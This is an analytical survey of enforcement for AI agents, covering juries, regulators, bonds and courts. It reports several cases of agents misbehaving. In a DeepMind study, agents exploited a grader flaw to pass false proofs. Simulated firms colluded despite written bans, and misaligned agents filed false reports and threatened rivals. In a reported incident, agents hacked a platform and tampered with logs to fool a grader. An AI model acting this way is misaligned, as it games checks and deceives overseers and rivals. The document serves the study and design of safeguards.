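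Requiring everyone's agreement lets one honest outsider stop a crime, but it also means that one dishonest outsider could block harmless actions or protect another organisation's offender. The scripted C never tried either, and enforced the rules on A and B correctly.

Study 4 also doesn't show that CoordX was necessary. Moving from C's platform to the shared record introduced signatures, separate copies and independent judges together. The researchers didn't test a neutral judge, or a central host that had to give everyone signed copies of the log. Either might have prevented many of the false convictions with less overhead. Pre-registration and published data make it hard to hide bad results, but the researchers still chose which alternatives to compare with their own system.

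### Refusing an act or punishing it

In eight runs across Studies 1 and 2, the software blocked all 124 attempted crimes, 109 of them by Anchor. Blocking didn't depend on Anchor fearing a penalty or on a victim filing a report. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so a list of forbidden acts has to cover substitutes too.

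Results from Ng and Shen's market also favour prevention. Its 18 agents had to trade to prosper, but either side could take the goods and deliver nothing. The table gives the total benefit to honest agents over 200 rounds as more cheats joined.

| Mechanism | Benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Court that hears complaints | 852 |
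| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The court charged 1 to file a complaint and paid the victim 3 if it succeeded. If the complaint failed, the filer paid a further 2. Filing was therefore worthwhile only if the complaint had a better than 60% chance of success. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the fine for the small number of prosecutions. A fine for false complaints protects innocent defendants, but it can also discourage real victims from filing, much as UMA's bond discourages people from disputing an answer they know to be wrong.

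Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so small differences are unreliable. One early attack raised the honest agents' benefit by 14%, about as much as the most damaging attack lowered it. The gap between the mediator and the court is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. But the mediator was designed to be neutral, and C's conduct as host shows how much depends on that neutrality.

As with Claude Code's classifier, a wrongful refusal takes no deposit, but repeated refusals can make an agent much less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. An agent using it solved 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. They didn't measure this loss of usefulness in the town, where the software removed four tools that had no legitimate use.

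Most real tools have both good and bad uses. In the earlier example of an agent that paid $5,000 to a stranger, a ban on payments to new recipients would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped the company from paying a new supplier.

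## Juries and automated regulators among AI agents

When software can't block a harmful act without also blocking useful ones, the act has to be judged afterwards. In the simulated town, a fixed program or a scripted host did this. Other researchers have used juries of AI agents, or software that works like a market regulator.

### Cheating with nobody to punish it

In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published a case study that began as a test of how agents collaborate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the set-up. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. The agents could use a bulletin board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They were told not to cheat and warned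 that any proof that bypassed the checks would be rejected, but only the grading software enforced this.

In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems legitimately. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. Others copied the trick from the library, and 27 minutes later the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34.

Of the agents, 9% dismissed the rules outright, 5% cheated after first refusing to, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. One agent that initially refused saw cheating go unpunished and reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Refusing to cheat also put agents at a disadvantage, because each problem went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof. Honest agents lost their chance of credit when other agents' false proofs were accepted first, much as Mango's depositors lost money because of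 an inflated price.

The objectors checked the library, warned others, called for a boycott and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. The newsletter Import AI (2026) noted that the objectors had no tools to stop the cheating.

Warnings can reduce cheating without any penalty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested how one cheat influences other agents. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents followed the cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But warnings were much less effective when agents could see that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was not labeled as accepted. Every false proof in DeepMind's library carried that signal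 of acceptance, because only accepted proofs were added.

The DeepMind researchers don't think a better grader would have been enough, because agents can find flaws faster than people can fix them. They point out that the shared library spread the cheating but also let others discover it. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, and recommend rules that participants help make and penalties that rise gradually.

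### Juries that can expel an agent

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents the powers the whistleblowers had lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. A hundred agents, most of them running the newer models Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon, again worked on 71 conjectures. Agents could review each other's work, and juries decided on sanctions, which included retracting a fraudulent proof from the library and expelling the agent responsible.

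Without these mechanisms, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, about the same as in the September run, where 34 of 71 were. In the tested runs with the mechanisms, the agents' institutions retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and sanctioned no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told the agents to watch one another.

But a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. These expulsions were provoked triggers, since the coalition caused them on purpose.

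A simple model helps explain why half is the danger point. Suppose the jurors for each case are drawn at random from a large population and decide by simple majority. The table shows how often the coalition would have that majority.

| Coalition's share of all agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

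Larger juries protect honest agents while the coalition is a minority and hurt them once it is a majority. Each expulsion also strengthens the side that won the case. If the coalition has 50 of 100 agents, its share rises to 56% after it expels ten honest agents, or falls to 44% if the honest side expels ten of its members.

Requiring 12 votes out of 15 would protect the innocent much better, because a coalition with half the population would fill at least 12 seats on fewer than 2% of juries. But on 98% of juries, the coalition would have at least the four seats needed to block a conviction, so its members would almost never be expelled.

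A coalition of half the agents may be more likely than the 14% cheating rate in the September run suggests, because agents that run the same model tend to go wrong together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws this conclusion about shared models from an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and warns that large groups could suddenly go wrong. On an open platform, one owner could also register many agents, as one person can vote through several wallets on UMA.

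Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than peer juries did, probably because a coalition couldn't gain seats on them by recruiting more ordinary agents. The risk with these juries lies with whoever appoints the jurors. In the simulated town, a dishonest host upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and the other organisations' agents suffered more wrongful sanctions than crimes. Peer juries have no single appointing body to corrupt, so they may be safer where agents come from many owners and nobody trusts a common authority.

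The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents come from a different model family than the agents. The same advice makes sense for jurors, although the studies of AI judges in the first section found that different models still share many errors. A commercial AI court could supply outside jurors, but several such courts might run the same few models.

A jury's verdict can also depend on how the software records votes. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three AI reviewers assess attempted proofs. Two reviewers rejected a proof on its merits. The third returned a technical error, which the system stored as a rejection, so the decision looked unanimous. That default is sensible for proofs, because nobody should rely on a proof that a reviewer hasn't read. But if a jury deciding whether to expel an agent used the same default, a juror's technical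 error would count as a vote to expel.

### What Lean can settle for a jury

It is easier to believe that no agent was wrongly sanctioned over a proof than over most other conduct. An honest agent accused of fraud can ask jurors to run its proof through Lean, and every juror who does so should get the same answer. Dishonest jurors can still ignore the result, which is why software checks didn't prevent the takeovers.

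Automated checks are incomplete even in mathematics. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that Lean checks a proof against its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. If an agent proves a badly translated version of a conjecture, its claim to have solved the problem is false even though the proof is valid. Whether the agent deserves a penalty depends on whether it noticed the mistranslation.

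Most accusations between working agents could not be checked by a program the way Lean checks proofs. Honest jurors could read the same messages and still disagree about whether an agent had lied, as in the earlier example of a shop said to be closing. The absence of wrongful expulsions in disputes over mathematical proofs is therefore little evidence of how often juries would convict an innocent agent in these cases.

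### A market regulator with published rules

An automated regulator avoids the kind of capture that juries face because its verdicts don't depend on a vote. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested one in simulated markets in *Institutional AI*. In each market, two firms, each run by a language model, sell two products. The firms choose how much to produce each round, and prices fall as total output rises. In the earlier experiment they set out to replicate, a firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can still divide the market by each leaving one product to the other, so that both face less competition and can charge more.

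The regulator follows a "governance graph", which Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) define in a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, as a set of states, such as fined or suspended, connected by the permitted moves between them. Before the first round, the software publishes the graph, the size of each fine and the conditions for every move. A detector then compares public market data with fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for output that changes in step, stays unusually similar, or becomes concentrated in one firm or one product. A second program applies the penalty and logs it, but it can make only the moves in the published graph.

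The penalties escalate:

- A warning costs nothing.
- A fine takes 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
- A suspension stops all production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two rounds of acceptable conduct and can use it to lower its fine by one level. Alternatively, it can return to good standing by avoiding further violations.

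The researchers compared this regulator with a market that had no rules and with one where the firms' instructions banned collusion. They ran each version 90 times and graded collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more concentrated and specialised production was than it would be if the firms competed independently.

| | No rules | Written ban | Automated regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
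| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The regulator lowered the average grade for all six combinations of models. The ban had mixed results. When both firms ran GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more under the ban than without any rules.

These results don't quite isolate the effect of the fines, because every round the regulator also told each firm its status and advised it to spread production across both products. The written ban included no such notices. A version with the same notices but no fines would have helped separate the two effects. The firms also kept notes and saw up to 30 rounds of market history. *Deliberative Curation* warns that sanctions deter poorly when agents keep no memory between tasks, so fines might work less well on such agents.

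It is also unclear how much customers gained. The grades measure concentration and specialisation, which the detector also monitors. Two firms that learned to share each product evenly would get a good grade even if they still produced too little. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines themselves. The fine in one sample notice was $1,442. If that was typical, the average of 4.7 fines per run would explain about half the fall in profit compared with the market without rules.

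### Who the regulator may have fined wrongly

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the detector's thresholds to keep false positives low, because wrongful fines could discourage firms from competing. They accepted that the detector would miss some collusion in the early rounds. They also made suspension hard to trigger. The software suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the suspicious conduct hadn't lasted long enough. It is reasonable to require repeated evidence for the heaviest penalty, but this prevents wrongful suspensions only if the harmless pattern doesn't also repeat.

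The researchers did not measure how many warnings and fines were wrong, and the results are consistent with very different error rates. The regulator issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Collusion was only mild in 43 runs, and the regulator must have acted in at least 34 of those. Perhaps early penalties stopped the firms from colluding, or perhaps the detector penalised firms that had done little wrong. To find out, the researchers could run the detector on firms programmed to compete independently and count how often it flags them.

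A calculation shows how an honest firm could get into trouble. If the price is $100 when nobody produces anything and falls steadily with output, as in the experiment they replicated, two independently competing firms divide a product according to their costs. With $c_L$ as the lower cost and $c_H$ as the higher one, the cheaper producer's share is

$$\frac{100 - 2c_L + c_H}{200 - c_L - c_H}.$$

When the two firms' costs are $40 and $50, the cheaper producer makes 64% of the product. The regulator measures concentration by summing the squares of the firms' shares, which gives 0.54. A firm can regain good standing only while this figure is at most 0.65, so the limit leaves some room for honest competition. But if the cheaper producer's cost were $25, it would make 80% of the product and the figure would be 0.68. To regain good standing, it would then have to make less of the product it can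 make more cheaply than its rival. A limit that works in one market can therefore be wrong in another, as can a slashing percentage copied from another network.

The researchers' condition for deterrence also leaves out the risk of penalizing the innocent. Like Becker's, it compares the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the rules, without Polinsky and Shavell's correction for that risk.

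Publishing the rules lets a firm see why it was fined and how to recover. It also shows a dishonest firm which measurements to keep within limits, and the researchers acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. They suggest training future agents on the regulator's sanctions and rewards. This would favour any behaviour that avoids fines, whether independent competition or collusion that the detector misses.

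### Agents that report their rivals

In these markets, the firms could influence the regulator only through their production. Reporting systems give agents a more direct way to hurt a rival. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested such systems in three simulated settings, in which marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbots competed for users' preference, and agents fished from a shared lake whose stock could collapse. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report violations. Removal was permanent and ended an agent's rewards.

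Half of the agents in each group were bad. Some of these had learned from examples of poor advice and insecure computer code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. Others were told to win aggressively, and some versions of their instructions included hints or explicit orders to misuse reports.

Ye and Steinhardt first removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot settings, the bad agents trained on unrelated examples filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of these agents wrote in their reasoning that they were using reports against competitors, though nobody had taught them to. A few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals.

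On the lake, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Overfishing there harms every other agent, so even a selfish agent gains from reporting the one responsible, whereas an advertiser gains from removing any competitor, honest or not. But bad agents instructed to win aggressively did file false reports, which removed most agents from the lake within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model check each report. It read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's explanation, and removed the accused agent only if it found a clear violation. This helped in nearly every case, but reporters still faced no penalty for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This worked very well against agents explicitly ordered to abuse reports, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes.

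Their more careful versions keep a reliability score for every reporter. In the version they favour, it is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)},$$

where $v$ is the number of reports the checker has upheld, $f$ the number it has rejected and $k$ the weight of a rejection. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With $k = 3$, one rejected report lowers the score to 1/3, and the system then waits for other reports against the same agent before checking. The reporter loses influence but stays in the system.

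The growing penalty prevents an agent from hiding false reports among true ones. After ten upheld and ten rejected reports, the score is 0.07, compared with 0.52 if every report counted equally.

The table shows how well each method separated agents that broke the rules from those that didn't. A score of 1 means the method did no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots, explicit orders to abuse reports |
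|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Also remove rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

In the first three columns, the bad agents are those trained on unrelated examples. The growing penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. According to Ye and Steinhardt's summary, the best method had half the false-positive rate of the simplest one when both caught the same share of violators. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also used less computing for checks than checking every report would.

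Half the agents in these populations were bad, the same share at which DeepMind's peer juries became vulnerable. The bad agents couldn't take over here because an outside checker had to confirm every violation, which makes the system more like an independent jury. The even split also makes the results look better than they would if violations were rare. If only a few agents broke the rules, a method with the same error rates could remove mostly innocent agents, as in the first section's example.

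Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the growing penalty could become a problem over longer periods. An honest agent with nine upheld reports and one rejected has a healthy score of 0.73. If it keeps the same accuracy until it has 90 upheld and ten rejected, its score falls to 0.36, and its report alone no longer triggers a check. The checker's mistakes would also count against the agent. Letting old rejections expire, as warnings do under the governance graph, would protect long-serving reporters, but it would also help a liar who waits for rejections to expire.

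Ye and Steinhardt used a larger model to determine which agents had actually broken the rules. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents. It tended to miss violations, so some removals they counted as wrongful may have been deserved.

They conclude that enforcement can shape agents' behaviour, but "only when designed to anticipate becoming part of the system they govern". In their experiments, this meant expecting false reports from the start. They didn't test attacks on the checker. The checker reads the reporter's explanation, so an agent with a good score might get a rival removed by writing a persuasive but false one.

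## Bonds and courts proposed for AI agents

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent that lost its place could not come back. On an open network, its owner could register a replacement within minutes, and a victim might never learn who the owner was. Under recent proposals, agents would therefore have to deposit money before they act. Several companies are also planning or building courts, some with AI jurors, to decide disputed cases.

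### Harm without a reachable defendant

A lawsuit compensates a victim only if the victim can identify a defendant who is able to pay. *Whom Do You Sue?*, by Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming's law school, begins with this point. Alston was also first author of the survey of blockchain penalties, and Legal Theory Blog presents his newer work in *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). Sometimes the person behind an agent is anonymous, has no money or lives where the victim can't enforce a judgment. In other cases, many agents cause harm together although each one's actions are harmless on their own.

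Lawsuits work well enough when the owner is known. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because about 700 of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) notes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez also says nobody has yet documented an agent that runs on its own rented server with its own money, though current technology would allow it. Alston's argument doesn't depend on such agents, since anonymous and penniless owners raise the same problem. For example, a shell company can own an agent openly but have no money to pay damages.

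Alston then argues that a bond deters better than a lawsuit because the loss is immediate, depends on a condition fixed in advance, and comes out of money the agent itself controls. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 by breaking a rule. A 10% chance of a $5,000 judgment has an expected cost of $500, so the agent would still expect to profit. An 80% chance of losing a $1,500 bond has an expected cost of $1,200, which is more than the gain. Alston therefore also prefers bonds for some owners whom a court could identify, such as those with too little money to pay damages.

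This assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, cares about the money, but Anchor kept offending in the simulated town whatever the penalty. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, offers a justification that doesn't depend on deterrence. Maritime law lets a creditor have a ship arrested and sold even if its owner is unknown or insolvent. A bond could likewise compensate victims even if it didn't deter the agent, provided that money can repair the harm, which it can't do when, for example, a patient's psychiatric records have been published and can't be made private again.

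Alston's last premise is that such bonds already work in practice. His evidence comes from staked blockchains and from busy commercial venues that hold back a reserve and act when some measure crosses a threshold. Both have dealt with anonymous and hostile participants at machine speed. But the blockchain record is most convincing for double signing, where two signatures identify the key responsible. It is much weaker evidence about harms that emerge from the conduct of many agents, which are central to Alston's case for bonds.

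### The five features

Alston's proposal combines five features:

- Every agent must have a bond to hold the credential that identifies it.
- The venue where the agent operates holds the money and has a priority claim on it.
- Software takes the money when a defined trigger occurs.
- Exclusion from the venue applies to the same credential.
- The bond also covers harm to third parties that arises from the interaction of many agents.

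Each feature has precedents, but according to Alston, no earlier proposal for AI agents combines all five.

Exclusion works only if a new credential is hard to get, and blockchains have not found a way to ensure that. Alston and colleagues acknowledge that "permanent" removal of a validator is in effect temporary, because its operator can top up the stake and return under a new identity. Investigators can sometimes trace the coins, but tracing takes too much skill and effort to automate.

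Automatic triggers are also hard to apply to harm that arises from interaction between agents. Suppose 100 trading agents each sell when a price drops by 2%. One sale is harmless, but together they cause a crash that costs other people $1 million. A trigger based on misconduct would not fire, while one based on selling during the crash would take $10,000 from each seller, including an agent that sold to pay its owner's rent.

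One could defend the $10,000 as a charge for a risky activity, like a compulsory insurance premium. In that case, it would be wrong to also exclude the agents or record the payment as an offence. Alston's design attaches both money and exclusion to one credential, so the venue would need to take the money without excluding the agents.

### Why Alston names no optimal bond

Alston deliberately does not recommend a size for the bond. Once a penalty exists, an agent that optimises for a goal will take it into account, and so will the people or software that deploy it. Suppose a sales agent loses $500 if it contacts more than 100 strangers in an hour. It might stop at 100 and have a second agent contact the rest, or pay the $500 whenever a campaign is worth $2,000. A bond that suited the agent's earlier behaviour would then be the wrong size.

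Alston expects agents to adapt to rules faster and more completely than people do. He outlines the choices rather than giving a figure: which triggers resist manipulation, where to hold the money so that it stays within reach, and which decisions to leave to people. He thinks lasting differences between venues are beneficial and that nobody needs to standardise them away.

Lopez recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. If a penalty depends on logs that an agent can edit, the agent has a reason to edit them, so any trigger should use records the agent cannot alter.

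Alston argues for human discretion because, as Alston and colleagues pointed out in the survey, rules fixed in advance can't cover every decision. In a venue for AI agents, software could freeze a bond at once and a person could then decide whether to take it, somewhat as the network Q divides the work. In the trading example, that person could ask why each agent had sold, but 100 bonds would stay frozen in the meantime.

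### Small operators and ways around the bond

A bond is harder on people with little money. At 10% interest, a $5,000 bond costs a company $500 a year, while a student with no savings may be unable to post it. The survey found the same problem on blockchains, where the 32 ETH needed to run an Ethereum validator keeps many people out. Pearson compares capital requirements to a tax that pushes activity into less regulated places if it is too high. If the requirement is too low, the agent has little to lose.

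Insurance could help, as it does for drivers who couldn't pay for a major accident themselves. Suppose 2% of agents deserve to lose a $5,000 bond each year. An insurer that can't tell the agents apart must charge at least $100 a year per agent. If another 1% lose their bonds to false triggers, the premium rises to $150. Honest operators would then pay for false triggers even if none affected their own agents.

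Pearson warns that insurance works only if an agent's loss history stays attached to it, because an agent could otherwise escape a bad record by changing its identity. An agent could also spread its activity over several identities, so that a penalty on one takes only a fraction of its money, or pay a person to open an account for it. It might rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines. It is also unclear how an ownerless agent would join such a system, since it needs money to register and, unless somebody lends it the money, must already have earned some outside the system.

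Every agent needs computing power, so Pearson suggests requiring a credential to buy it, which would make evasion harder. Broughel replies in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that such requirements would work only for agents that depend on lawful services. Most agents may depend on them most of the time, but fully independent agents would largely escape the requirements.

Pearson's approach would also make mistakes more harmful. If an agent needs one credential for payments, websites and computing power, a false trigger that suspends the credential stops the agent from working. An agent with several independent accounts could keep working after losing one of them. Having several accounts also helps dishonest agents, so a venue can't easily make bonds harder to evade without also making wrongful suspensions more harmful.

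### When a larger stake leaves less to lose

Reputation is a weak restraint on an agent that can abandon its identity, and one might expect a large stake to make up for this. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can, at any point, keep working honestly or take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new identity. A long, good record attracts more business, which gives the agent more future income to lose but also more money to steal.

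A stake adds to the loss from cheating, but it also raises the cost of honest work. Gatta and colleagues point out that it can therefore change how much effort an honest agent puts into quality. A simpler calculation shows how a larger stake could even weaken deterrence. Suppose an agent earns $\pi$ a month and expects $T$ more months of business. Locking up a stake $K$ costs it a share $c$ of the stake each month. If it loses both the stake and its future business when caught, its total loss is

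$$K + T(\pi - cK) = T\pi + K(1 - cT).$$

The stake strengthens deterrence only if $cT$ is less than 1. The table uses earnings of $100 a month and 24 months of business.

| Stake | Loss if locking it up costs 1% a month | Loss if it costs 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $1,000 | $3,160 | $2,200 |
| $2,000 | $3,920 | $2,000 |

At a cost of 5% a month, the larger stake takes so much of the agent's future profit that the agent has less reason to protect its place. Few owners face costs that high, but over ten years of business, about 10% a year would be enough to cancel out the benefit of a stake.

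The result is different if a caught agent can return immediately under a new name. It keeps its future business and has to lock up a stake whether it cheats or not, so it loses the full value of the old stake when caught. Bonds are therefore most useful where agents can easily get new identities, which supports Alston's choice of anonymous agents as his main case.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) instead proposes limiting what an agent can lose. Auditors test how reliably an agent follows constraints, rejects false information and changes its behaviour when it should. The weakest of the three results determines which contracts the agent may accept and caps their total penalties. An agent that delegates work is also liable for its sub-agent's violations.

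The ceiling also limits the damage from false triggers. Baxi allows only tasks with rules that a machine can check, which avoids many contested triggers but excludes most open-ended work. Certificates lose value over time. For example, a score of 0.8 that decays by 5% a month falls below a limit of 0.6 after nearly six months. If that lowers the agent's ceiling while earlier contracts are still open, its total possible penalties could exceed the new ceiling. Baxi's proof assumes that the ceiling always holds, so the system would have to close or cover those contracts.

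### How TRUST prices an honest mistake

*TRUST*, the design in which auditors vote on the reasoning of AI models, shows what a bond costs someone who makes honest mistakes. By the pay-off formula in the first section, with reward $R$, penalty $P$ and chance of slashing $p_{\text{slash}}$, an auditor breaks even at an error rate of

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{R}{R + P\,p_{\text{slash}}}.$$

With the figures from the first section (a reward of 1, a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of slashing), the limit is one error in six votes. An example in the 2025 version of *TRUST* has a reward of 6 and a penalty of 8, which puts the limit at errors in 60% of votes.

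| Auditor's error rate | Pay per vote, reward 1 and penalty 10 | Pay per vote, reward 6 and penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 20% | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The paper assumes that human auditors err 30% of the time. The harsher terms would drive these auditors away. The paper's own terms pay them well, but would also pay someone who tossed a coin. To keep the average honest auditor and drive out the guesser, the error rate at which an auditor breaks even would have to lie between 30% and 50%. With a reward of 6 and a 50% chance of slashing for each error, that means a penalty between 12 and 28.

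Auditors with a good record of correct votes are less likely to be slashed for an incorrect one. In the same example, the chance ranges from 20% for a perfect reputation to 50% for the worst. The reputation score is a running average of correct votes, so an auditor who errs 30% of the time will average about 0.7. The chance of slashing is then 29%, and pay rises from 3.0 to 3.5 per vote. According to the paper, an honest auditor has less than a one in $10^{80}$ chance of ending a day of 1,440 votes without a profit, even at the lower rate of pay.

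That tiny number is based on the assumption that honest auditors can expect a profit on every vote, which fails if the consensus is wrong. Suppose five human auditors decide by majority. One never errs, and each of the other four has a 10% chance of being malicious and otherwise errs 30% of the time, as in the paper. The perfect auditor is outvoted about 15% of the time. Under the harsher terms, those losses cut the auditor's average pay from 1 to 0.12 per vote.

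The problem is worse when all the other auditors make the same mistake. The one auditor who sees the mistake expects to lose 5 per vote under the harsher terms and 4 under the paper's, while an auditor who shares it earns the full reward. Auditors would learn to copy common errors, as UMA's voters learn to predict the majority.

The 2026 version of *TRUST* guarantees correct results with up to 30% malicious participation, but honest auditors could still be wrong together. In its experiments, the system was right 72.4% of the time, more often than the alternatives. One safeguard would be to mix in questions with known answers and slash auditors only for errors on those. Votes on other questions could still affect the verdict and the auditor's reputation. This would protect a lone dissenter's money, but the operator would need a steady supply of test questions that auditors couldn't recognise.

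### What the identity standards leave out

Nobody can collect a bond without knowing which agent posted it. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, gives agents three public registries, for identity, reputation and validation (checks of an agent's work). ERC-8183, a draft from February 2026, covers payment. A client puts money in escrow, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. By September 2026 both drafts were in use on several blockchains, according to *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), an article by the blockchain project Moonbeam.

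ERC-8004 leaves payments to other systems. More importantly for Alston's plan, it doesn't tie an agent to a verified person or company. Gatta and colleagues observe that a public history doesn't make anyone accountable if the agent can easily start a new one. A client can learn from the registries that an agent has done 500 jobs well, but not whom to sue if the next one goes wrong. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026, is meant to help by making agents traceable to whoever launched them.

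Developers had also not settled who should receive an agent's bond when its work fails. Moonbeam wants it to go to the victim. This is fair when the complaint is true, but it rewards false complaints. Suppose a client has put $100 in escrow and the agent has posted a $50 bond. A client who falsely claims that the work failed can get $150 and keep the work. If the evaluator wrongly upholds one false complaint in ten, filing one is worth $15 on average, and a rejected complaint costs the client nothing.

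A deposit of $17, forfeited when a complaint fails, would remove that gain. A client with a genuine complaint and an 80% chance of success would still expect to receive about $117. Destroying the bond would also reduce the temptation, but the victim would get only a refund. The deposit looks like the better choice as long as the evaluator recognises most genuine complaints.

Bonds can also run out. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one commenter praised a design in which each agent funds its own reserve, because one bad agent can't drain a shared pool. But the commenter asked what happens if the reserve drops below the promised amount during a job. For example, an agent with 2 ETH in reserve might promise 1.5 ETH of cover to one client and then lose 1 ETH to another. The first client would have only 1 ETH of protection left and would never have agreed to the extra risk. Setting aside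 a separate amount for each job would prevent this, but would tie up more of the agent's money.

### Courts with AI jurors

An evaluator's decision may need an appeal, and ordinary courts are too slow and expensive for a dispute over a $100 job. Albert Castellana, the chief executive of GenLayer Labs, thought of a court for AI agents after a custodian misplaced two keys and a staking company he had run lost $150 million. Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* reports that the experience showed him how slow and costly the legal system was. He expects that within a decade agents will have disputes faster than any existing court can handle them.

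Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* (2026) reported the launch of Internet Court in July 2026, describing it as a standard for arbitrating disputes between AI agents in automated commerce. Outside experts could test whether the court's verdicts are right by judging a sample of its cases, including cases that nobody appealed, without seeing the verdicts.

The payments company Circle has a similar plan for its blockchain, Arc. In October 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a system that would use both AI models and people to judge disputes over agents' work, then either pay the agent or withhold the money. Allaire gave no sign that the system was already running, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026).

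Including people makes sense because adding more AI jurors on appeal may achieve little. In Kohli's test, nine AI judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes because they made many of the same mistakes. If the average correlation stays at 0.391, Kohli's formula gives a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.56 independent votes, however many judges join the panel. Going from nine AI jurors to 100 on appeal would therefore add less than half an independent vote, and one human arbitrator who makes different mistakes could add more.

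People can't hear every case, though. If agents complete a million jobs a day and 1% end in a dispute, hearing each case for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours a day. If AI jurors settle 95% of the disputes and people hear the rest, the human work falls to 125 hours a day. The saving depends on the losing side accepting most of the AI verdicts, or on a fee that discourages weak appeals. A fee that is small for a large company may stop a small operator from contesting a false accusation.

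A payment dispute also differs from a penalty when the evidence is unclear. If jurors aren't sure that an agent broke a rule, they can leave its bond alone, and the accuser usually loses nothing further. When the dispute is over $100 in escrow, jurors have to award the money to someone, and if they choose wrongly, they may cheat an honest agent or an honest client. They could split the sum, but a client who expected this would have a reason to dispute good work and get half the price back.

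A party may also be able to manipulate AI jurors by writing submissions that influence the model instead of proving the facts. Circle's human arbitrators could catch some of these cases on appeal, if the losing party can afford to appeal.

### No known slashing of an AI agent for misconduct

As of early December 2026, there is no known published case of an AI agent losing a bond for misconduct in live use. Blockchains have slashed hundreds of validators, nearly always for operators' mistakes, and Polkadot wrongly took deposits from automated staking miners. None of these cases involved a language-model agent that chose to break a rule. The sanctions described earlier for such agents took place in simulations.

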